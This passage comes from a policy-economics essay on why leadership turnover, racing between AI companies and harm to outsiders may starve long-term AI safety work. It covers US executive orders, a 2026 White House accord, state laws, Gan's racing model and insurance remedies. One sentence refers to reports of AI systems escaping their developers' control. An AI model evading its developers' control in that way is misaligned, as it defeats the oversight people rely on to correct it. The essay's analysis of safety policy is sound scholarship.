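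| White House accord of September 2026 | Six companies | From 2027, if audits lead to changes | There is nothing to repeal, and companies can stop |
| State laws | Large AI developers | From 2026 in California, 2027 in New York and 2028 for audits in Illinois | By repealing them, or by passing a federal law that overrides them |

President Biden signed the order on *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. By July 2024, agencies had completed every task due within 270 days, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. It was one of 78 Biden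 orders and memoranda that Trump rescinded that day.

Biden issued the order even though little of his term remained, so this case shows a successor reversing a policy rather than a politician neglecting the future. The loss was only partial. In June 2026 Trump signed his own AI order, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of its tasks resemble those in the order he had revoked. The new order asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners receive them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The two administrations seem to disagree less about testing than the revocation suggested, but the government still lost more than a year in which agencies could have built on the earlier work.

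The federal testing centre has changed without any election. The Biden administration created it within the Commerce Department as the AI Safety Institute. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since. The centre has also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform.

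In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to have three of the centre's senior officials report to two presidential advisers. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Either way, the centre's influence would depend more on who was president. The loss of two directors in a few months may be a more immediate problem, since neither had time to finish even a one-year project.

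### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord on AI safety. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and have a board committee review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility of turning the promises into law later.

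The accord followed alarming reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, much as public interest in levees followed Katrina. It also suits politicians with short horizons, because the companies pay for it and the first results come quickly. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December the companies must have a team to monitor model safety, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

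Trump cannot run for president again, and the next president takes office in January 2029. The accord is not a law, so his successor could neither repeal nor enforce it. Its survival depends mainly on whether the companies still find it useful. Many of them have made similar promises before. In September 2023 Nvidia was among eight companies that promised internal and external security testing before releasing AI systems, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). That promise did not formally end when Biden left office, yet three years after making it, Nvidia agreed to outside checks again.

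### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make some AI safety practices mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described as the first such requirement in any state (2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

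The Illinois audits are a small exception to the argument from turnover. The governor signed the law in July 2026, near the end of a term that finishes in January 2027, before the audits begin. But politicians gave up little by supporting them, because the cost falls on a handful of very large companies based mostly in other states, and Illinois taxpayers and voters pay very little of it. Canadian politicians gave up more when they raised almost every worker's pension contributions.

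The delay also gives the law's opponents time. Until 2028, nobody will have read an Illinois audit report or made money from writing one. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik found that American reforms were more likely to last when they led companies and other groups to make investments that depended on the reforms. Once audit firms have hired staff and AI companies have changed their procedures, more people will have a reason to defend the law.

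The main threat to these laws may come from the federal government. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* explains that a presidential order of December 2025 sought to replace state AI rules with a national policy. An order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override all three at once. It has already considered a limit on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in 2025, as Taft's *Executive Order 14148* notes.

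### Making policies last

Laws generally last longer than executive orders. Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act in January 2021, in the last weeks of Trump's first term. The Act has outlasted two changes of president and is still in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*), where a note beneath it shows that Biden's order was revoked. This comparison somewhat overstates how durable laws are, because the Act mainly organises and supports research, which few people oppose. A law that imposed heavy costs on AI companies would face more opposition.

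*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracks every domestic programme that the federal government created between 1971 and 2003. Congress often ended, reorganised or cut these programmes, and was more likely to do so when the balance between the parties had shifted since they began. Turnover among politicians can therefore undo laws as well as executive orders, though more slowly.

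Congress can also stop a policy by cutting its funding, without repealing the law behind it. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on new technology. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the office, which closed, though the law that established it is still in force. A law creating an AI testing agency would give little protection unless the agency had a reliable source of money, such as fees from the companies it tested.

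Agencies are less permanent than people often think. David Lewis found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that 62% of the federal agencies created after 1946 no longer existed by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. He later found that agencies more insulated from presidential control lasted longer. Politicians may give more insulation to agencies they already expect to last, so insulation may not explain the whole difference.

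Central banks provide the best-known evidence that independence changes what an institution does as well as how long it lasts. Politicians can gain votes by cutting interest rates before an election and leave the inflation to their successors. Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993) that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no less growth. But a strong dislike of inflation may lead countries both to keep it low and to make their central banks independent. Inflation figures are also published monthly, so the public can tell whether a central bank is doing its job. An equally independent AI safety agency could go years without a comparable measure of success.

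Staggered terms prevent a new president from replacing everyone at once, and longer terms leave fewer seats to fill. If five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, about three seats will become vacant during a four-year presidency, which is enough to change the majority. On the Federal Reserve's board, which has seven governors with 14-year terms, only two seats would normally become vacant, but governors often leave early, so presidents can appoint more.

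The protection also disappears if a president can dismiss members early. The Federal Trade Commission has five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, and its founding law allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members without accusing them of any of these.

Canada's pension rules protect the future differently. Changing them requires agreement from several governments elected at different times. An AI safety fund that Congress could close only with the consent of most states would be similarly hard to abolish, but also hard to improve. Pension planners can reasonably expect people to age in 2040 much as they do now, but a testing method written into law in 2027 might be useless for the models of 2030. It might be safer to protect the agency's budget and its right to test models, while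 leaving it free to change its methods.

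## Turnover compared with racing, harm to outsiders and short timelines

Even if turnover shortens people's horizons, it can explain only part of any shortfall in long-payoff safety work. Suppose managers who expect to leave soon fund none of the three interpretability teams in the earlier example. Their short horizons explain why team A doesn't get its $20 million, and the externality explains the other $40 million in missing funding. Society loses $125 million in net benefits. Team A accounts for $70 million of that loss because it would do the most good per dollar.

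Machine learning researchers seem to think that work on rare disasters is especially neglected. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a survey of them in which 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. When the survey's examples included everyday problems like biased decisions, about as many respondents wanted more, but fewer wanted "much more". Companies already have a commercial reason to fix faults that annoy customers.

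The example of the three teams leaves out competition, which may matter more than either turnover or harm to outsiders.

### What makes companies hurry

The economist Li Gan models the effect of competition in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, three AI companies each divide their computing power between capability research (which produces stronger AI), safety research and serving customers. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies put 50% of their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of a catastrophe that ends all three companies.

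Slowing down gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability arrives, which makes every later model less dangerous. It also means spending longer with each model, and a model in use could cause a catastrophe in any month. With Gan's figures, the benefit of the extra learning outweighs this added risk. Gan's calculation adds up the monthly risks into a cumulative hazard, which is 1.39 at full speed. If all three companies took a month longer, the hazard would fall by 0.083, which the paper writes as 8.3% a month. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise from 25% to about 27%.

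A company that delays alone achieves only a third of this reduction, or 2.75%, because its rivals carry on. The delay also costs it 2.75% of what it expects to earn at the end of the period. Discounting accounts for 0.25%, because the money arrives a month later, and the contest for commercial leadership accounts for the other 2.5%. Arriving a month late cuts the company's chance of winning that contest from 33.3% to about 31.7%, a loss of one-twentieth, and the prize makes up half of its expected earnings. The company gains nothing overall by delaying, so it keeps racing.

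Gan calls the reduction in hazard that would persuade a company to accept another month's delay the racing hurdle. The formula is:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three companies, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Without the contest, it would be 0.75%, including 0.5 points because each company ignores the danger it creates for the other two. A common rule that set the same pace for every company would remove both the contest's effect and those 0.5 points, leaving 0.25%.

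The model also leaves out losses to people outside the companies. Counting them would further lower the hurdle under a common rule, but by at most 0.25 points, because the companies already have a strong joint interest in slowing down. Gan assumes a very high risk of a catastrophe that would destroy them too. Outsiders' losses matter much more for harms that a company would survive.

All these figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the discount rate and the size of the prize. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that companies would put exactly 50% of their computing power into capability research. As a result, the contest accounts for all the hurry that discounting and shared hazard can't explain, including any that really comes from causes outside the model.

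### Adding a chance of leaving

Turnover is one of those missing causes. Nobody leaves in Gan's model, but we can add a departure rate. Suppose the person who sets a company's pace has a constant chance of leaving each month, and gets nothing from the company's later success if they leave before the takeoff period ends. A month's delay then reduces that person's expected reward by the sum of the departure rate and the discount rate.

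A departure rate of 2.5% a month would have the same effect as the whole contest, because 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) is also about 8.3%. That rate means an expected tenure of 40 months, or yearly retention of about 74%. Three companies run by people who leave at this rate would race at full speed even if there were no prize for arriving first.

The table compares the possibilities. The two rows with departing leaders are not in Gan's paper, but they use the research shares and risks that Gan reports for the same hurdles.

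| Who sets the pace | Hurdle, per month | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies with a contest, nobody leaves | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Competing companies without a contest, leaders leave at 2.5% a month | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Competing companies without a contest, nobody leaves | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule, chosen by leaders who leave at 2.5% a month | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
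| Common rule, nobody leaves | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Turnover does more damage when companies also ignore the danger they create for one another. It adds 63 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe among competing companies, but 27 points under a common rule. The contest between companies also does more damage when they ignore this danger. Gan finds that removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but only 39% if the companies already count all the hazard they create. The importance of either cause therefore can't be given as a single percentage.

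Fewer than 2.5% of executives seem to leave each month. In Terry's data on listed American companies, 12.3% of top executives left each year, or about 1.1% a month. At that rate, turnover would account for about 3.3 points of the 8.3% hurdle, or 40%, and the contest would need to account for about half. Turnover would matter less for executives who keep shares when they leave. If they kept half of their reward, it would account for only about 1.5 points. The heads of the leading AI companies have also stayed much longer than 40 months. Demis Hassabis has run DeepMind since 2010, Sam Altman has run OpenAI since 2019 apart from a few days in 2023, and Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since 2021.

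The answer is very different if the technology is less dangerous, because it then takes less impatience to make a selfish leader hurry. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, a month's delay is worth only 1.7%. A departure rate of about 0.3% a month, which means an expected tenure of 26 years, could then make leaders hurry as much as the contest does. So we can't tell from the calculation how much of the actual race comes from turnover, only that fairly ordinary turnover could matter if leaders lost everything by leaving.

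That condition rules out most of the people who come and go. We can't put customer churn into the formula, because an AI company that replaces the customers it loses can still win the prize. Shareholders can sell their stake before the period ends. Most researchers lose something by leaving, but they don't set the company's pace. Even a chief executive may want to prevent a catastrophe that would happen after they resign, if only because it could kill them. The calculation fits a leader who cares about success while in charge but not about what happens afterwards.

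### Patience in other models of the race

Whether impatience speeds up a race depends on when the companies get paid. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that can speed up or pause while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A lower discount rate makes it easier for them to keep pace with safety research instead of racing ahead. The danger grows as the leading model gets further ahead, and a patient company gives more weight to later danger. If turnover makes leaders less patient, it should make racing more likely in this model too.

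Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a different result for companies that must decide when to stop development for good. If each can immediately see the other stop, the limits on how far they go don't depend on the discount rate. Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a company's profits by 2% but carry a 1% chance of destroying them. A leader who expects to stay for three years would gain 2% of three years' profits and lose 1% on average. Both amounts are larger for a leader who expects to stay for thirty years, but the gain is still twice the loss, so both leaders continue. In this model, companies with patient leaders can still take too much risk.

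In Gan's model, the reward comes only at the end, so people who may leave have a reason to rush. Real AI companies earn money from today's models while competing for a larger reward later, so the effect of turnover probably lies between the two results.

Rivalry can also keep companies racing towards artificial general intelligence even though the winner can expect to be worse off for winning. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide their resources between speed and safety, and finds that this happens when enough of them compete. Longer contracts for managers would not remove the fear that another company will get there first.

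The leaders' own statements also suggest that rivals matter more than short tenure. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh report that he replied "I think so", and that Amodei agreed but said such an agreement would be hard to enforce. This is weak evidence, since few executives would publicly blame their own impatience.

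### Short timelines

Turnover matters much less over short periods. If 80% of a group stays each year, 72% remain after 18 months and 11% after ten years. At a 10% discount rate, the required multiple is 1.6 for an 18-month wait and 24 for a ten-year wait.

Some forecasters think the most important period is very close. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) predict that in 2027 an AI company will probably be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that companies don't deliberately slow down. The main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

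The same group's forecasts have changed quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes in August. Even the group's most aggressive forecast at that time gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now infer from METR's estimate. Their forecasts have also been too early. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as the group's best-known scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

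If the latest forecasts are right, research that takes ten years to become useful may come too late. Suppose such research costs $20 million and would bring a company $100 million in ten years. At a discount rate of 10%, that benefit is worth about $39 million today. But if there is a 70% chance that somebody will build dangerously capable AI before the research is finished, making it useless, the expected benefit falls to about $12 million. That is less than the research costs, so even an owner who never planned to sell would turn it down. A company may therefore neglect ten-year research because of its forecasts, even if it has little staff turnover.

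Turnover may still have done harm in the past. A ten-year programme that began in 2016 would be finishing now, when it would be very useful. Research that would have taken people ten years may also take much less time if AI does most of the work.

A faster takeoff would make racing worse. If the takeoff period lasted 12 months instead of 18 and the contest stayed as strong, companies in Gan's model would put 95% of their computing power into capability research, leaving nothing for customers. Slowing down would make turnover more important. Under Gan's common rule, the takeoff period lasts 69 months. If 80% of people stayed in their jobs each year, only 28% of those who agreed to the rule would still be in their jobs at the end.

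### Choosing a remedy

If leaders hurry because they expect to leave, longer vesting periods could help. Suppose that half of the 7.5 points Gan attributes to the contest come instead from leaders with an expected tenure of 80 months. Removing the effect of turnover would then cut the hurdle to 4.5% and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, the figure Gan reports for a contest half as strong. If all 7.5 points come from the contest, longer vesting periods would not help.

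Liability deals with harm to outsiders. If courts made the company pay for all the harm that teams B and C could prevent, it would gain $60 million by funding team B and $35 million by funding team C, so it would fund both. But a manager who expects to leave in 2028 may not worry about a lawsuit in 2031, so liability works better when the people in charge also have long horizons.

A company also can't pay more than it owns, and lawyers call it *judgment-proof* if that isn't enough to compensate its victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little sign that this is a serious problem for most major AI developers, because they could raise about $20 billion, the amount it considers. Its author, Cristian Trout, doubts that their chief executives would behave very differently if they had to keep that much cash available. But the multi-trillion-dollar disaster in the earlier example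 would cost far more than $20 billion, so this finding doesn't apply to it.

A spending minimum worked well in Li's simulations of health insurance, but companies in a race may respond to one differently. When Gan requires each company to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the companies take the extra from serving customers and also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on capability research to the same safety requirement lowers it to 4%. The model probably exaggerates how readily companies would stop serving customers, because customers bring in no revenue during its takeoff period.

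Using a separate model, Gan (2026) finds in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that shifting computing power from customers to safety, especially early in the takeoff period, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers would lose services worth about two months of normal use. Knowledge gained early makes all later models safer, so the earliest customers would give up the most, and many of them might later cancel. They would still benefit, because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they subscribed.

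Taking computing power from capability research can hurt customers less if the company already uses most of its computing power for that research. In one company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, which is above the threshold for this effect in Gan's model.

Voluntary promises may not last long enough. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI much more capable than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, days after both team leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had taken second place to products, so the resignations may have resulted from weak support for the work as well as contributing to its end.

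A speed limit shared by all the companies addresses the race directly. In Gan's model, if one company slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. If all three slow to that pace, it falls to 6%. A rule that could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47%. The White House accord requires audits but sets no speed limit, so Gan expects the companies to race as fast as before.

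Companies could also end the race by publishing every capability advance immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. In practice, they would publish late or keep some research secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

A common rule needs monitoring, because a company that secretly broke it could still take the lead. Fudenberg and Koh show that if companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing forever can become the rational choice for both. Faster monitoring doesn't always help at first, because when companies only partly trust each other, quick detection means each loses little by waiting for the other to stop first, so neither may stop. Longer tenure would do little to reduce this distrust unless it also gave leaders time to build a record of keeping agreements.

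### Insurance and yearly policies

Insurance can give managers a reason to prevent accidents that probably won't happen while they are in charge. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident. Most managers will have left before it happens. If the company has to buy insurance, a fair premium of $200 million a year appears in its accounts immediately, and a manager who halves the risk can save $100 million the following year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes this argument about managers who hold their posts for only a few years.

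The argument works better for the content filter than for the interpretability programme. Yearly premiums bring forward the cost of a rare accident, but they fall only once the research reduces the risk. If that takes until year four, a manager who will leave after two years still sees only the cost of the research.

Liability insurers, like health insurers, can lose a customer before the safety work they paid for saves them money. Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If such a policy ended in 2028, the insurer would owe nothing for a claim made in 2031, even if the insured company had made the mistake in 2027.

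Older liability policies often covered any mistake made while the policy was in force, no matter when the claim arrived. This gave insurers a longer interest in safety, but it could also ruin them. Workers exposed to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s brought very costly lawsuits decades later. By the time such claims arrive, the customer may have closed, in which case the insurer can't raise its premium, and the employee who priced the policy may have left. Trout cites a suggestion that these employees sometimes charge too little for slow-developing risks, to win business now and leave the losses to their successors.

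Trout favors requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Companies couldn't switch to a rival insurer, so the mutual would keep most of the savings from safety research, like the single insurer in Li's simulations. Its members would in effect share the cost of research that none of them would fund alone. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance. But Trout also points out that a mutual would have little reason to fund completely new ways of building AI that had no bearing on its members' existing products.

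Experience with pollution insurance somewhat supports concentrating on catastrophes. Trout reports that insurance seems to have reduced disasters such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, while its effect on frequent, minor pollution has been weak or even harmful. But insurers understood oil tanks well enough to inspect them, and nobody yet knows how to inspect an AI model for every dangerous tendency. An insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one has to charge both the same premium.

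Liability insurance also rewards companies for avoiding lawsuits, even when doing so doesn't reduce harm. An insurer might advise an AI company to keep fewer records of its safety discussions, because the records could help a victim prove negligence. That would save money in court but make it harder for new staff to learn what their predecessors knew. Trout argues that strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove negligence, would make this tactic less useful.

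### A study that could isolate turnover

A randomised trial inside several AI companies could measure how much turnover affects long-payoff safety work. It could start with researchers who already lead projects. A lottery would give half of them a guaranteed four-year appointment with the same team and leave the rest on their usual terms. Since all of them would be existing employees, the longer appointments could not attract a different kind of applicant. The trial would resemble Argentina's lottery for legislators' term lengths, but it would measure long-payoff safety work.

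Each project leader would then propose how to use their team's time and computing power for the coming year. Independent reviewers who didn't know the lottery result would estimate when each project was likely to pay off. The main outcome would be the share of resources going to safety projects expected to take more than two years to pay off.

Two comparisons would help rule out other explanations. The first is with safety work that pays off within months. Longer appointments should have little effect on it, just as turnover had no clear effect on tests for sore throats in Li's study. The second is with long capability projects. If those increased as much as long safety projects, turnover would be discouraging slow research in general rather than safety research in particular.

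A second lottery could test whether people avoid long projects because they would lose the benefit if they left. It would offer half of the leaders in each group a bonus in year five if reviewers judged their project a success, even if they had left the company by then. If losing the benefit is the problem, the bonus should do most to encourage long projects among leaders without guaranteed appointments. If it makes no difference, they may be more worried that a successor will cancel the project.

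If 30% of project leaders on ordinary terms proposed a long safety project, the trial would need about 90 leaders in each group to detect an increase to 50%, or about 350 to detect an increase to 40%. These figures assume an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies have that many suitable leaders, so several would have to take part, and an outside organisation would need to keep their research plans secret from one another.

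The researchers could also record when a rival released a major new model. If leaders with guaranteed appointments abandoned long projects after a release as often as everyone else did, that would suggest competition was cancelling out any benefit of longer tenure. There are too few chief executives for a lottery, so researchers would have to study them around events fixed in advance, such as the dates when their shares vest. The trial of project leaders could produce its first results within a year, because it would measure which projects people chose without waiting for them to succeed.
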